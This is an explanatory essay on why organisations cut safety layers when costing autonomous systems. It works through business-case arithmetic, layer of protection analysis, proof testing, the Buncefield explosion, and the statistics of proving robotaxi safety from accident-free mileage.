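# Why Safety Measures Get Cut When Autonomous Systems Are Costed

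## Safety layers and the business case for automation

In September and October 2017, Uber's self-driving unit went from two people in each test car to one. The US National Transportation Safety Board examined the change after one of the cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. It reported that the unit called the change an operational decision that let it run more test cars.

An autonomous system is a machine or program that takes in information about its surroundings or task, chooses an action and carries it out without a person deciding each step. Examples include self-driving cars, aircraft autopilots, production-line robots, programs that decide benefit claims and AI models that write and run code. Organisations usually adopt such systems to save labour or get more work done. Because the systems make mistakes, sometimes when nobody is watching, their owners add safety layers.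 A safety layer is a technical or human measure that can stop a fault from becoming an accident when other measures have failed.

*How Complex Systems Fail* (Cook, 1998) explains that where failure would have serious consequences, people add layers of defence over the years, such as backup equipment, training, certification and work rules. A catastrophe then requires several failures together. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a review of past disasters written for people who build AI, warns against assuming that safety layers fail at random, since risk depends on how the parts of a system interact. For instance, a rushed schedule can reduce testing, staffing and maintenance at once.

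### What each layer does, and what it costs in normal work

Every safety layer imposes some friction, meaning the time, money, lost output or inconvenience that it adds to normal work.

Redundant sensors give a system more than one way to perceive the same thing, in case one sensor breaks or misreads. Uber's test cars combined radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, so that one sensor might pick up what another missed. The extra sensors raise the price of every unit. They also complicate the software, because engineers must decide which reading it should use when two conflict.

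An interlock prevents a machine from running in a dangerous state, such as with a guard open. An automatic stop halts a machine that is already heading toward danger. Two-hand controls on power presses are an old example, in use for many years before 1974 according to *Functional safety*, a column by a machine-safety consultant (Nix, 2014). The press closes only while the operator holds a button with each hand, so neither hand can be in the press. Such devices keep people and moving machinery apart. Their main drawback is delay. A robot has to wait for the gate to close, and false stops occasionally interrupt work when there is no danger.

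Run-time monitoring means instruments or software that watch a system as it works and raise an alarm when its behaviour leaves the expected range. It catches faults that tests before launch did not trigger. It can also watch people. After the 2018 crash, Uber's unit installed a camera system that chimes and sends a report to a supervisor when the person at the wheel looks away from the road for several seconds. The supervisor then has to look at the video, so even a false alarm takes up staff time.

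In human supervision, a person watches a running system and can take over or stop it. Uber trained its operators to sit with their hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot above the brake. In human review, a person checks a proposed action before it takes effect. For example, an official reads a refusal of benefits before the letter goes out, or an engineer reads a model's code before it runs. Supervision and review both guard against errors that only someone who understands the situation would notice, and both require paying wages. Review also delays every item, including those without errors.

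Independent validation is testing or assessment by people who did not build the system and do not answer to those who did. It guards against the builders' shared assumptions and their wish to be finished. The assessors charge a fee, but delaying the launch often costs more.

### How a project wins approval

Before a firm automates, somebody normally has to show that the project will pay. Managers base their approval on a business case, which calculates the project's costs, savings and payback. It compares the purchase price with the value of the labour saved and the extra output. *Capital Investment Analysis*, a guidance page for manufacturers from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives "Is a new robotic system cost effective?" as a typical question.

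The simplest test is the payback period. *A Guide to the Smart Investment Tools* (Thomas, Kneifel and Parekh, 2024) defines it as the year in which benefits first exceed costs. Payback is easy to explain, but it ignores any costs or benefits after that year, and its basic form treats a dollar in three years as equal to a dollar now.

Net present value corrects for timing. It rests on a discount rate, the yearly return that would persuade someone to wait for their money. At 10 per cent, $1,100 in a year's time is worth $1,000 today. The formula adds up every year's money in minus money out, after shrinking each year's figure according to how far off it is:

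NPV = Σ (Iₜ − Cₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ, for t = 0 to T

Here Iₜ is the money coming in during year t, Cₜ the money going out, r the discount rate and T the number of years under study. A positive net present value means the firm expects the project to return more than the discount rate. Many firms also calculate the internal rate of return, the discount rate at which net present value is zero. In a 2001 survey of 392 chief financial officers that Thomas and colleagues cite, about three-quarters used each measure always or most of the time.

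Suppose a factory is considering a robot cell to pack boxes. All the figures in the table are invented. The discount rate is 10 per cent, and each year's gain arrives at the end of the year.

| | Robot cell alone | With added safety layers |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase and installation | $360,000 | $360,000 |
| Second sensor and interlocked guards | none | $50,000 |
| Independent validation | none | $30,000 |
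| Labour saved per year | $180,000 | $180,000 |
| Staff time to watch the cell, per year | none | −$30,000 |
| Extra output per year | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| Running costs per year | −$20,000 | −$20,000 |
| Net gain in a full year | $200,000 | $150,000 |
| Start of work | at once | after three months |
| Payback | 1.8 years | about 3.2 years |
| Net present value over five years | $398,000 | $95,000 |
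| Net present value over three years | $137,000 | −$101,000 |

In practice the law sets a minimum for the middle column, and people inside the firm argue about what to add beyond it. Both versions are worth buying over five years, but over three years the cell with the added layers appears to lose money, even though the machine is the same. A firm that requires payback within three years would also reject that cell, which would have paid back in 2.9 years without the three-month delay.

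### Where safety enters the sum

The added layers appear in the table as purchase cost, staff, lost output and delay. The purchase cost includes design and documentation as well as hardware. Nix reports that some practitioners estimate that designing and documenting a machine's safety controls can take up to 90 hours. Lost output comes from slower running and false stops, and it is easy to measure because production managers already count units per hour.

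Uber's self-driving unit reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. At the time of the crash in Tempe, Arizona, it employed 254 operators there for 40 cars, more than six per car even with only one in each, presumably because they worked in shifts. The second person, called an event tagger, had used a laptop to follow the car's path and note anything unusual. A new tablet made that job simple enough for the person in the driver's seat to do. Sarah Abboud, an Uber spokesperson, told the Pittsburgh radio station WESA that with new cars arriving every day, the company could make better use of its existing operators "rather than hiring on a ton more". She said the change was not a safety hazard because operators were rigorously trained, and the company still put two people in a car when it tested new hardware or software. Fortune (2018), citing a New York Times report, noted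 that some employees had raised safety concerns about the change.

The company's stated reasons for removing the second operator treated the job as data entry, which a better tablet had made unnecessary. That may have been a fair description of the job, but the second person could also watch the road, and the company's reasons don't mention this. When the unit returned to public roads in December 2018, it put two people in the car again, and this time it specified in writing that the one in the passenger seat was to act as a redundant monitor.

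Delaying launch for a validation step also delays the savings from automation, so the step costs far more than the assessor's fee. In the invented example, the fee is $30,000 and the three-month wait loses another $37,500. Kroll and colleagues write that people in organisations often see safety and risk work as adding cost, delaying projects and slowing new functions, and that when a project falls behind, it tends to make up the time by cutting safety margins. One of their cases is the submarine USS *Scorpion*, which sank with its crew after the US Navy had cut safety-critical work from its overhaul to get it back to sea sooner. The cause of the sinking is still disputed, so the case is better evidence that schedule pressure reduces safety work than that the reduction caused the loss. At AI companies, they describe targets that reward releases and safety reviewers who lack the power to stop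 one. They argue from case histories and do not measure how common the pattern is.

### Certain costs and an accident that does not happen

All of these costs are close to certain, fall early, and have their own lines in the accounts. The benefit to the firm is avoiding an accident, but nobody can say when that accident would have happened, and the table has no line for it. Adding a line for expected loss, the probability of an accident in a period multiplied by its cost, might make the right-hand column look much better.

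Thomas and colleagues describe a spreadsheet that can attach a probability to any cash flow, including an event that either happens or does not, so an analyst could enter a crash with its likelihood and cost. But the analyst would have to think of including the crash and defend both estimates to colleagues, whereas the price of a sensor comes from the supplier's quotation. The quicker online version of the tool takes only the total money in and total money out for each year, and cannot test how uncertain those figures are.

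Common habits of financial analysis widen the gap. The Association for Financial Professionals (AFP), a trade body for corporate finance staff, found that 41 per cent of survey respondents in 2019 analysed less than three years of a project's cash flows, up from 11 per cent in 2013 (AFP, 2020). An analysis that short counts the full price of a guard that lasts fifteen years but less than three years of its protection. In AFP's *Calibrate Your Hurdle Rate with the Latest Research on Cost of Capital* (2026), 38 per cent of organisations demand a return above their cost of capital to allow for additional risk. A firm that uses the higher figure as its discount rate also gives less weight to future accidents. A $1 million loss in year five counts as $621,000 today at 10 per cent, but as $497,000 at 15 per cent. In the same survey, 63 per cent of respondents examine pessimistic scenarios, but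 the risks they discuss there are mostly interest rates, trade, regulation and whether a project will run to plan, and they do not mention injuries.

RMI, a clean energy non-profit, says traditional cost-benefit analyses of investment in industrial processes largely overlook the value of reducing risk. RMI wants more of that investment and is not writing about safety devices, but it describes the same omission.

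Credit inside the organisation follows a similar pattern. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) is about manufacturing defects and how firms improve their processes, and its title comes from an interviewee's remark. According to *Superstitious Learning*, an account of the work in The Systems Thinker, prevention takes time and its results are uncertain, whereas a worker can repair a defect at once and be seen to have done it, and companies reward people for fixing urgent problems. A manager who pays for a safety layer is in much the same position as the person who prevents a defect.

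### When less safety spending may be right

Some safety work is probably waste, because a firm could remove it without a meaningful rise in risk. The friction a safety layer adds is protective only when it lowers the chance or size of a loss by enough to justify it. Nix, who earns his living from machine safety, complained in 2014 that almost twenty years after a European standard for safety-related controls came in, nobody knew whether it had reduced injuries. He found no data showing that machines were safer than they had been fifteen years before. He pointed to a 2012 study by the German machine-tool builders' association, in which most injuries happened to technicians who were troubleshooting or repairing a machine while its safety systems were bypassed or offline. Making safety circuits more reliable does little to protect technicians who have to switch them off. Nix's column is an old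 opinion piece, and missing data cannot show that the controls fail. He accepts that safety systems reduce injuries when they are working, but he questions whether further gains in reliability are worth the money, or whether builders would do more good by spending it on making machines safer to repair.

A different objection is that the system automation would replace has accidents too. Net present value always compares a project with a base case, which is usually carrying on as before. In another invented example, people running a process have twelve accidents a year, and the automated version would have eight. Delaying the launch by three months for a validation step would then lead to one extra accident, so the step would have to prevent at least one later accident to avoid raising the total. If safety layers make the automated system too expensive to buy, the twelve accidents a year continue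 indefinitely.

The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion depends on the automated system being safer, and before launch much of the evidence for that has to come from the testing that causes the delay. It also depends on the system taking over work that people would otherwise do. Uber's unit stopped carrying passengers in its test cars in November 2017, so the extra cars replaced few if any trips by human drivers. Putting them on the road sooner could prevent accidents only if it led to an earlier launch of the finished product.

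## How a safety measure is valued

To include avoided accidents in a business case, a firm can use this sum for one safety layer and one kind of accident:

Yearly net value = demand rate × (1 − probability of failure on demand) × loss per accident − yearly cost of the layer − yearly cost of false stops

A demand is a situation in which an accident will follow unless the safety layer acts. The demand rate is the average number of demands in a year, and the probability of failure on demand is the chance that the layer does not act when one occurs. The avoided loss is the expected loss in a year without the layer minus the expected loss with it. It equals the demand rate times the probability that the layer acts on a demand times the average loss per accident.

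For example, a warehouse is deciding whether to buy an independent stop system for its driverless forklifts. The forklifts already have their own sensors and brakes, and the law doesn't require anything more. The new system would stop a forklift about to hit someone after the forklift's own equipment had failed. All the figures in this example are invented.

| | Calculation | Per year |
|---|---|---|
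| Demands | one in 100 years | 0.01 |
| Accidents prevented | 0.01 × (1 − 0.01) | 0.0099 |
| Avoided loss | 0.0099 × $3,000,000 | $29,700 |
| Purchase, spread over ten years | $200,000 ÷ 10 | $20,000 |
| Upkeep | | $20,000 |
| False stops | 500 × $60 | $30,000 |
| Total cost | | $70,000 |
| Net value | $29,700 − $70,000 | −$40,300 |

The firm would leave the system out based on its own figures, and better engineering would not change that decision. A stop system that never failed would avoid $30,000 a year, only $300 more, and one that never stopped a forklift by mistake would still cost $40,000.

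Bridges and Mohandas (2026), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis*, describe nearly the same calculation for chemical plants. They multiply the cost of an accident by the drop in its yearly frequency and by the safety measure's service life, usually 25 years, then compare the result with the measure's full cost, including lost production. Both work for a consultancy that has done many hundreds of these studies. They warn that a firm cannot use the calculation to escape a legal duty, argue against established good practice or justify an intolerable risk.

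### Where the estimates come from

Estimating the demand rate starts with a hazard analysis, in which a team lists what could go wrong with a design, what would cause it and how serious the consequences could be. For the serious scenarios, many companies then use layer of protection analysis (LOPA), a simplified calculation of how often an accident would happen despite the existing safeguards. According to AIChE, the American professional body for chemical engineers, specialists at a 1997 conference agreed that a book on the method was needed, and it was published in 2001.

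The analyst first estimates the frequency of an initiating event, the fault or mistake that starts the sequence. They then multiply that frequency by the probability of failure on demand of each independent layer of protection. The analyst may also multiply by conditional modifiers, such as the probability that someone is close enough to be hurt.

In the warehouse, somebody might step into a forklift's path once a year. If the forklift's own equipment fails to stop it one time in ten, and the person fails to get clear one time in ten, the demand rate on the new system is 1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 a year, or once every 100 years.

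The analyst then compares the answer with the highest accident frequency that the company will tolerate. If the limit is one such accident in 10,000 years, the present frequency is 100 times too high, and the company needs another layer with a probability of failure on demand of 0.01 or less. This analysis doesn't use prices, so a company could conclude from a LOPA that it needs the stop system, and from the calculation above that the system is not worth buying.

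Engineers express the reliability they need as a safety integrity level (SIL). The levels come from IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems, and its counterpart for refineries and other process plants, IEC 61511. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a workshop from an industry group, gives these bands for layers that act on demand:

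| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Factor by which the layer reduces accidents |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to below 0.1 | more than 10, up to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to below 0.01 | more than 100, up to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to below 0.001 | more than 1,000, up to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to below 0.0001 | more than 10,000, up to 100,000 |

At exactly 0.01, the forklift stop system is at the reliable end of SIL 1. The level also determines how rigorously a firm has to design, document and operate the system, so a higher level means spending more on engineers' time as well as on parts.

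To check whether a design reaches its level, engineers look up each component's failure rate in manufacturers' certificates or industry databases. They then add up how much the sensors, the control logic, and the valves or brakes that do the stopping contribute to the overall chance of failure.

Companies often take the loss per accident from a standard table. The sample table in Bridges and Mohandas's paper runs from $10,000 for an injury that needs first aid, through $1 million for a severe injury, to $10 million for a death.

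False stops are easier to price, and some firms have software for it. Cenosco's *SIS Spurious Trip Calculator*, a page from a maintenance-software handbook, describes a program that calculates the yearly return on extra hardware that prevents false stops. The hardware counts as justified if the return exceeds 15 per cent. According to the handbook, the calculation rarely includes safety.

### Proof tests

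Some faults in a safety layer announce themselves, for instance when a sensor stops sending a signal. Others stay hidden until the layer has to act. To find them, a firm carries out proof tests, which Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Testing and Maintenance*, describe as carefully planned periodic tests meant to reveal every hidden dangerous fault. For a layer with a single channel, meaning no backup, engineers use this approximation:

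Probability of failure on demand ≈ λ × T ÷ 2

Here λ is the number of undetected dangerous failures per year and T is the number of years between proof tests. The formula divides by two because a fault can arise at any time between tests, so on average it has been there for half the interval when the test finds it. The forklift stop system has 0.02 such failures a year and is tested yearly, which gives 0.02 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.01. In another set of university slides, *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, Lundteigen and Rausand treat the result as the average share of time that the layer is out of action. The forklift stop system would therefore be out of action, without anyone knowing, for about three and a half days a year.

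*Partial Proof Testing Example*, from the UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), restricts the approximation to layers that face no more than one demand a year and no more than two demands between tests. It also assumes that repairs are quick. The forklift system easily meets the limits on demands.

Testing costs money, partly because a full test often means stopping work. *How to decide the proof test frequency?*, by the safety consultancy Risknowlogy, says every operator faces a dilemma between this cost and not knowing whether the layer still works.

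Suppose the yearly test accounts for $5,000 of the forklift system's upkeep, and the firm decides to test every five years instead. This saves an average of $4,000 a year. The probability of failure on demand rises from 0.01 to 0.05, which lowers the avoided loss by $1,200 a year. The firm therefore calculates a net gain of $2,800 a year from testing less often.

When the stop system goes from working 99 times in 100 to 95, accidents that get past it become five times as likely, rising from one every 10,000 years to one every 2,000. The layer's calculated value barely changes because it still prevents nearly as many accidents, and it stays in SIL 1. Nothing looks wrong on the warehouse floor either, since the forklifts run as before and a stop system with a hidden fault may even cause fewer false stops.

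Partial tests are a compromise. HSE gives the example of an emergency valve with 0.016 dangerous failures a year, in a plant that shuts down for testing only every four years. The valve's probability of failure on demand is 0.032. Moving it part of the way every three months, without a shutdown, finds some of the faults and reduces that probability to 0.015. Even hourly partial tests would not bring it below 0.014, because only the full test every four years would find the remaining faults. HSE's failure rates are illustrative.

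Even a full proof test can miss some faults, which then stay in place for the life of the layer. *Effects on PFDavg due to changes during the operational lifetime*, from the industrial control equipment maker Yokogawa, adds a second term to the formula to account for them. If the forklift test found 85 per cent of hidden faults and the system lasted ten years, its probability of failure on demand would be 0.0235 instead of 0.01.

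The 61508 Association works through a larger example with three pressure sensors, a controller and two shut-off valves. In the first calculation, the system reduces accidents by a factor of 777. With the same equipment, the factor falls to 295 after the engineers allow for imperfect tests and raise their estimate of how many sensor faults disable several sensors together. For the valves, they assume that tests find 85 per cent of faults. That figure depends on their assuming that visual inspection finds all the faults in a category called "other", which makes up 18 per cent of the total.

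A test can disable a safety layer if it is not finished properly. In December 2005, a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield fuel depot in Hertfordshire, England, and the vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people. According to *Buncefield*, an account by the regulators who investigated (the COMAH Competent Authority), the tank's gauge had stuck and an independent switch that should have cut off the flow did not work. A padlock had to hold the switch's test lever in the working position. The maintenance contractor's staff seem to have thought the padlock was only meant to prevent tampering, and they did not fit it. After periodic tests, they left the lever either in a position that disabled the switch or where it could fall into that position.

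The approximation has no term for such a mistake, because λ counts hardware failures. The judge who sentenced the companies over Buncefield blamed the failings more on slackness, inefficiency and complacency. He noted that the prosecution had not presented cost cutting as a major feature of its case, so Buncefield is not a clear example of a firm saving money on tests.

### How far the answer moves

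The forklift result depends heavily on the demand rate and the loss, which the warehouse cannot look up. The table shows the yearly net value when each is about three times higher or lower, and when the loss is up to ten times higher.

| Demands | $3 million loss | $10 million loss | $30 million loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 300 years | −$60,100 | −$37,000 | $29,000 |
| One in 100 years | −$40,300 | $29,000 | $227,000 |
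| One in 30 years | $29,000 | $260,000 | $920,000 |

If an accident costs $3 million, the system pays for itself when demands come more often than once in 42 years. At one demand in 100 years, it pays for itself if an accident costs more than about $7.1 million. A firm that used Bridges and Mohandas's figure of $10 million for a death would buy the system.

The discount rate makes no difference to the original decision. Upkeep and false stops cost $50,000 a year, more than the $29,700 of avoided loss, so the firm would lose money even if the equipment were free. The rate matters when costs and benefits are close. If demands came once in 40 years, the system would gain the firm $42,500 over ten years without discounting. At 10 per cent, its net present value would be about −$51,000, because the firm pays the $200,000 at the start and the avoided losses arrive over the decade.

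Some companies weight the calculation towards safety. Bridges and Mohandas describe a principle under which a firm should reduce a risk unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Companies apply it by multiplying the benefit by a whole number that rises with the seriousness of the risk, for example 1 for minor risks and 2 for significant ones. A factor of 2 would raise the forklift benefit to $59,400, still short of the $70,000 cost, while a factor of 3 would raise it above the cost. Whether the measure passes would then depend on choosing 2 or 3, which is a judgement about how much a firm should pay for safety.

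Bridges and Mohandas recommend testing the result by changing one input at a time, particularly when a firm wants to show that it does not need to do more. In their example, the decision to stop adding protection holds until the cost of the accident reaches 162 per cent of the original estimate, or its frequency reaches 155 per cent. The forklift decision holds until either input reaches about 236 per cent of its estimate. Whether these margins are safe depends on how good the estimates are.

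### Errors in the estimates

After the Buncefield explosion, operators of UK fuel depots sent the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) their Layers of Protection Analyses (LOPAs) for tanks that might overflow. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined 15 of them for HSE, seven in detail. Only one included a sensitivity test, and that test varied a single input. The analysts' figures for the total frequency of initiating events ranged from 0.000235 to 11.8. The review's table gives no units, so part of that range may come from analysts using different units.

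The most common problem was that analysts copied numbers from tables in IEC 61511 without showing that the numbers suited the site. For instance, they usually gave an operator's response to an alarm a failure probability of 0.1 without giving evidence for it. Such a figure is a reasonable starting point, but in a spreadsheet it looks the same as a measured one. Chambers and colleagues reviewed only the documents, so the sites may have had better evidence for some figures than they saw.

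Averaging over a range of plausible rates can give a different answer from using a single best guess. If the warehouse's engineers thought that one demand in 30 years and one in 300 years were equally likely, they might settle on one in 100. But the average of the two rates is about one in 55 years, which would raise the avoided loss from $29,700 to $54,450 a year. That is much closer to justifying the system, but still not enough.

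Layers that depend on people or AI software are harder still to value, because no parts catalogue lists their failure rates, such as how often a tired reviewer approves a bad decision. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, propose pricing the actions of AI agents by their expected harm, but calculating that price still requires a probability of failure.

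Analysts also count the same protection more than once. One depot's study listed failure of the tank gauge as a possible cause of an overflow, then counted the gauge's alarm as protection against it, even though the alarm fails when the gauge does. The same study took credit for staff training and for the site's fire alarm and emergency procedures, which Chambers and colleagues said do not belong in a LOPA. Those two credits alone reduced the estimated risk by a factor of ten. Other depots used low staffing to argue both that few people would be near an explosion and that a death was less likely.

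Double counting makes the next layer look less useful than it is. Suppose the forklifts have a warning siren triggered by their own sensors, and the analyst counts it as a separate layer that works nine times in ten. The calculated demand rate on the new stop system falls to one in 1,000 years, and its avoided loss falls to $2,970. But the siren stays silent when the sensors miss somebody, so the true avoided loss is still $29,700.

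The new system may not be fully independent either. If dust causes one in five failures of the forklifts' own equipment, and the same dust blinds the stop system, the stop system's probability of failure on demand is about 0.2. Accidents would get past it about once in 500 years, compared with once in 10,000 on the original figures. In the 61508 Association's example, either of the two valves can shut the line, and the engineers assume that 10 per cent of dangerous valve faults affect both. On those figures, shared faults account for about nine-tenths of the pair's probability of failure on demand.

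Strict targets can make risk estimates less reliable. Bridges and Mohandas say that when a company sets its tolerable accident frequency very low, its analysts rely on more conditional modifiers to reach the target. They call these modifiers "fudge factors that cannot be validated", and Bridges, who helped originate LOPA, avoids using them. Their claim comes from their own consulting experience, but Chambers and colleagues also found that the depots' modifiers lacked justification and tended to be lower than expected. The mistakes went in both directions, however, as some of the depots' failure rates looked too cautious. The consultants who did most of the depot studies also generally recommended better overflow protection.

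The loss figure can be wrong because a few accidents cost far more than the rest. Suppose 49 out of 50 forklift accidents cost $3 million, but in the other one the forklift hits a rack of batteries and starts a fire that destroys the warehouse, at a cost of $250 million. The average is then $7.9 million, and the stop system is worth buying. If a firm calculated its average from 20 past accidents, there would be a two-in-three chance that none of them was such a fire, in which case its estimate would be $3 million. Even the correct average can mislead a small firm, because a single loss of $250 million might bankrupt it.

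The Buncefield investigators concluded that the explosion was far more severe than anyone could reasonably have anticipated from what was known at the time. In 2004, an analyst estimating the cost of a tank overflow from the record of earlier ones would probably have arrived at a figure much too low.

Firms may also price the injury and the damage but leave out later losses to the business. If the regulator closed the warehouse for two weeks at a cost of $300,000 a day, the loss would rise from $3 million to $7.2 million, just enough to justify the stop system. A manufacturer might have to recall every forklift of the same design, and a company that needs a licence to operate might lose it. Uber's self-driving unit did not return to public roads for about nine months after its fatal crash. Careful studies do count lost production. *Safety Instrumented Systems*, an engineering textbook, notes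 that some safety functions need a higher SIL to prevent economic or environmental losses than to protect staff. A firm's loss figure also leaves out other people's losses, which can be larger.

### Published estimates of cost and return

*Fostering Value Creation in the Oil & Gas Industry Through Safety-Related Investments* (Milanese, Salvador and colleagues, 2019) gives one of the more detailed estimates. It covers a petrochemical company with more than ten sites in Europe and over 5,500 automatic safety functions, each consisting of sensors, control logic and a device that acts, such as a valve. About 3,000 of the functions needed SIL 1 or higher, and about half of those were less reliable than they should have been. A closer review with LOPA cleared roughly 500, leaving about 1,000 in need of improvement.

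The improvements would cost €2.5 million a year for ten years and were expected to bring €57 million a year in benefits, or about €23 for every euro spent. The benefits included avoiding injuries, environmental damage, harm to the company's reputation and lost production. Returns varied widely even within one site. At one plant, an investment of €112,700 brought an estimated €4.3 million in benefits, while at another, €6,000 brought €21,200.

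There are reasons for some caution about these numbers. Employees of Arthur D. Little, the consultancy that did the study for the company, wrote the paper. Staff estimated the values in workshops, and the paper does not report whether accidents fell afterwards. The estimate covers only functions that had already failed a reliability check, where an upgrade is likely to do the most good, so it is weak evidence about the return on adding a layer to a system that already meets its target.

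Vendors make broader claims. Risknowlogy's *Every $1 Invested in Safety Returns $2 or More* attributes the return to fewer incidents, less downtime, lower insurance premiums and more reliable operation. The consultancy sells help with functional safety, so it gains if readers believe the figure. Milanese and colleagues' ratio is more than ten times as high, which suggests that there is no single rate of return. Nix, the machine-safety consultant who complained in 2014 about missing injury data, wanted regulators to record injuries caused by failed safety controls separately from other injuries. Without such records, nobody can check these estimates against what actually happened.

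Risknowlogy's *Unlocking the Power of Functional Safety* compares the $1.4 billion loss at Buncefield with the price of replacing the faulty switch, which it puts at $5,000 for the sake of argument. That comparison treats the explosion as certain. If a working switch had lowered the chance of such an explosion by one in 10,000 over its lifetime, the expected loss avoided would be $140,000. The switch would still be worth buying, but it would return 28 times its price rather than 280,000 times. The depot also already had a switch, less than 18 months old, on the tank that overflowed, and a replacement installed without its padlock could have failed in the same way.

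## Why a safety measure that works can look useless

Suppose the warehouse in the forklift example has installed the stop system, and a new manager removes it to save money. Demands come about once in 100 years, so the warehouse has a 95 per cent chance (0.99⁵) of getting through the next five years without an accident. With the system, the chance would have been 99.95 per cent. The accident log will probably be empty either way, but the accounts will show that removing the system saved $250,000 on upkeep and false stops.

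The manager will probably look right whether or not the decision was sound. If an accident costs $3 million, the firm's own figures support removing the system. If it costs $30 million, the system was worth $227,000 a year, and removing it was a serious mistake. The chance of five years without an accident is the same in both cases, because it depends on how often accidents happen, not on how much they cost.

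Waiting longer helps only a little. The chance of a clean record is still 90 per cent over ten years and 82 per cent over twenty, and the manager will probably have left by then. A company with 100 such warehouses could learn much faster, because it would expect about one accident a year if it removed the system from all of them.

### The rule of three

A record with no accidents puts an upper limit on how dangerous an activity is likely to be. Statisticians estimate that limit with the rule of three. If no accident happens in n trials, the accident rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence.

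If each trial has a probability p of an accident, the chance of n trials in a row without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high p makes a long clean record unlikely, and the rule uses the usual cut-off of 5 per cent. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for a small p gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

The trials can be flights, miles or years. After five years without an accident, the warehouse can rule out only accident rates above 3/5, or 0.6 a year, which is 60 times the engineers' estimate of 0.01. Confirming that estimate from the accident log alone would take 300 years without an accident.

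The figure of 3/n is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. The limit rises to about 4.7/n after one accident and 6.3/n after two. The rule assumes that the risk stays the same, so a firm that removes a safety layer cannot count the years when the layer was in place.

### One million driverless miles

On 3 September 2026, Tesla's vice-president of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, announced that the company's robotaxis had driven one million miles unsupervised. He presented the total as evidence of safety, according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026). The total had been 380,000 miles in late July, and then rose rapidly after Tesla had removed safety monitors from most of its cars.

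Even if no one died in those million miles, by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as three deaths per million miles, or 300 per 100 million. Potter, in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*, gives the federal estimate for all US traffic in the first half of 2026 as 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles, compared with 1.10 for the whole of 2025. A million miles without a death is therefore consistent with a death rate nearly 300 times that of human drivers.

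Nothing suggests that Tesla's cars are that dangerous. The distance driven is too short to tell good drivers from terrible ones. The next table shows this by giving the chance that a fleet has no deaths, assuming a human rate of 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles.

| Fleet's death rate | 1 million miles | 10 million miles | 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of the human rate | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
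| Same as the human rate | 99% | 90% | 36% |
| Ten times the human rate | 90% | 36% | below 0.01% |
| 100 times the human rate | 36% | below 0.01% | practically zero |

In December, Tesla claimed more than 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether this total included supervised driving. If all those miles were unsupervised and free of deaths, the limit would fall to 30 deaths per 100 million miles, still about 29 times the human rate.

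A million miles of driving provides more evidence about injuries, which are far more common. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, estimates that human drivers in Austin, where Tesla's service began, have 3.25 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, average drivers would have only about a 4 per cent chance of covering a million miles without an injury crash, so such a record would be evidence in Tesla's favour.

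Tesla has not supplied that evidence. James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, points out that the company has released no detailed safety data for its unsupervised driving. Before the July update it claimed "zero notable incidents", but it is unclear what counts as notable. Even if the claim meant no injuries at all, average Austin drivers would have had about a 29 per cent chance of matching that record over 380,000 miles.

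### How many miles would be enough

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, worked out for the research organisation RAND how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove themselves. Their simplest case is a fleet that never has a fatal crash:

n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(R)

Here n is the number of miles, C the level of confidence and R the probability of completing a mile without a death. The fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that it is no worse than human drivers, who then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The rule of three gives the same result. Driving that far would take 100 cars about twelve and a half years, running day and night at 25 miles an hour.

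Any real fleet will eventually have a fatal crash, and showing that it is safer than human drivers then takes much longer. Kalra and Paddock use this formula:

n = λ₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) ÷ (λ₀ − λ₁))²

The human death rate per mile is λ₀ and the fleet's is λ₁. The value 1.645 sets the confidence at 95 per cent, and 0.842 gives the test an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real improvement. If the fleet's death rate is 20 per cent below the human rate, showing it takes about 11 billion miles, which the 100 cars would need some 500 years to drive. Because the formula squares the difference between the two rates, small improvements take far more miles to show. A 5 per cent improvement takes 215 billion miles, while halving the death rate takes roughly 1.1 billion.

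Less driving is needed to demonstrate an improvement in less serious outcomes. Demonstrating a 20 per cent improvement takes 161 million miles for reported injuries and 65 million for reported crashes. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release, and would also need other methods, such as simulation and limited pilot schemes. Google's fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles at the time. According to Fortune (2016), Paddock said that even 10 million miles would not be enough to draw statistical conclusions about safety.

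Autonomous vehicles have driven much farther since then. Waymo, which began as Google's project, completed its first million miles with nobody at the wheel in January 2023 and passed 100 million in July 2025, according to BusinessLIVE's *Waymo robotaxis cover more than 100-million self-drive miles* (2025). By the end of June 2026 it had reached 271.3 million, close to Kalra and Paddock's threshold for a fleet with no deaths.

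Waymo's cars have been involved in fatal crashes, however. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes a multi-vehicle crash in San Francisco that killed one person and an Arizona crash that killed a motorcyclist. In August 2026, a Waymo was also involved in a crash that killed a pedestrian in Dallas. Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them, but the death rate for human drivers includes crashes in which the driver was not at fault, so a fair comparison has to count these too.

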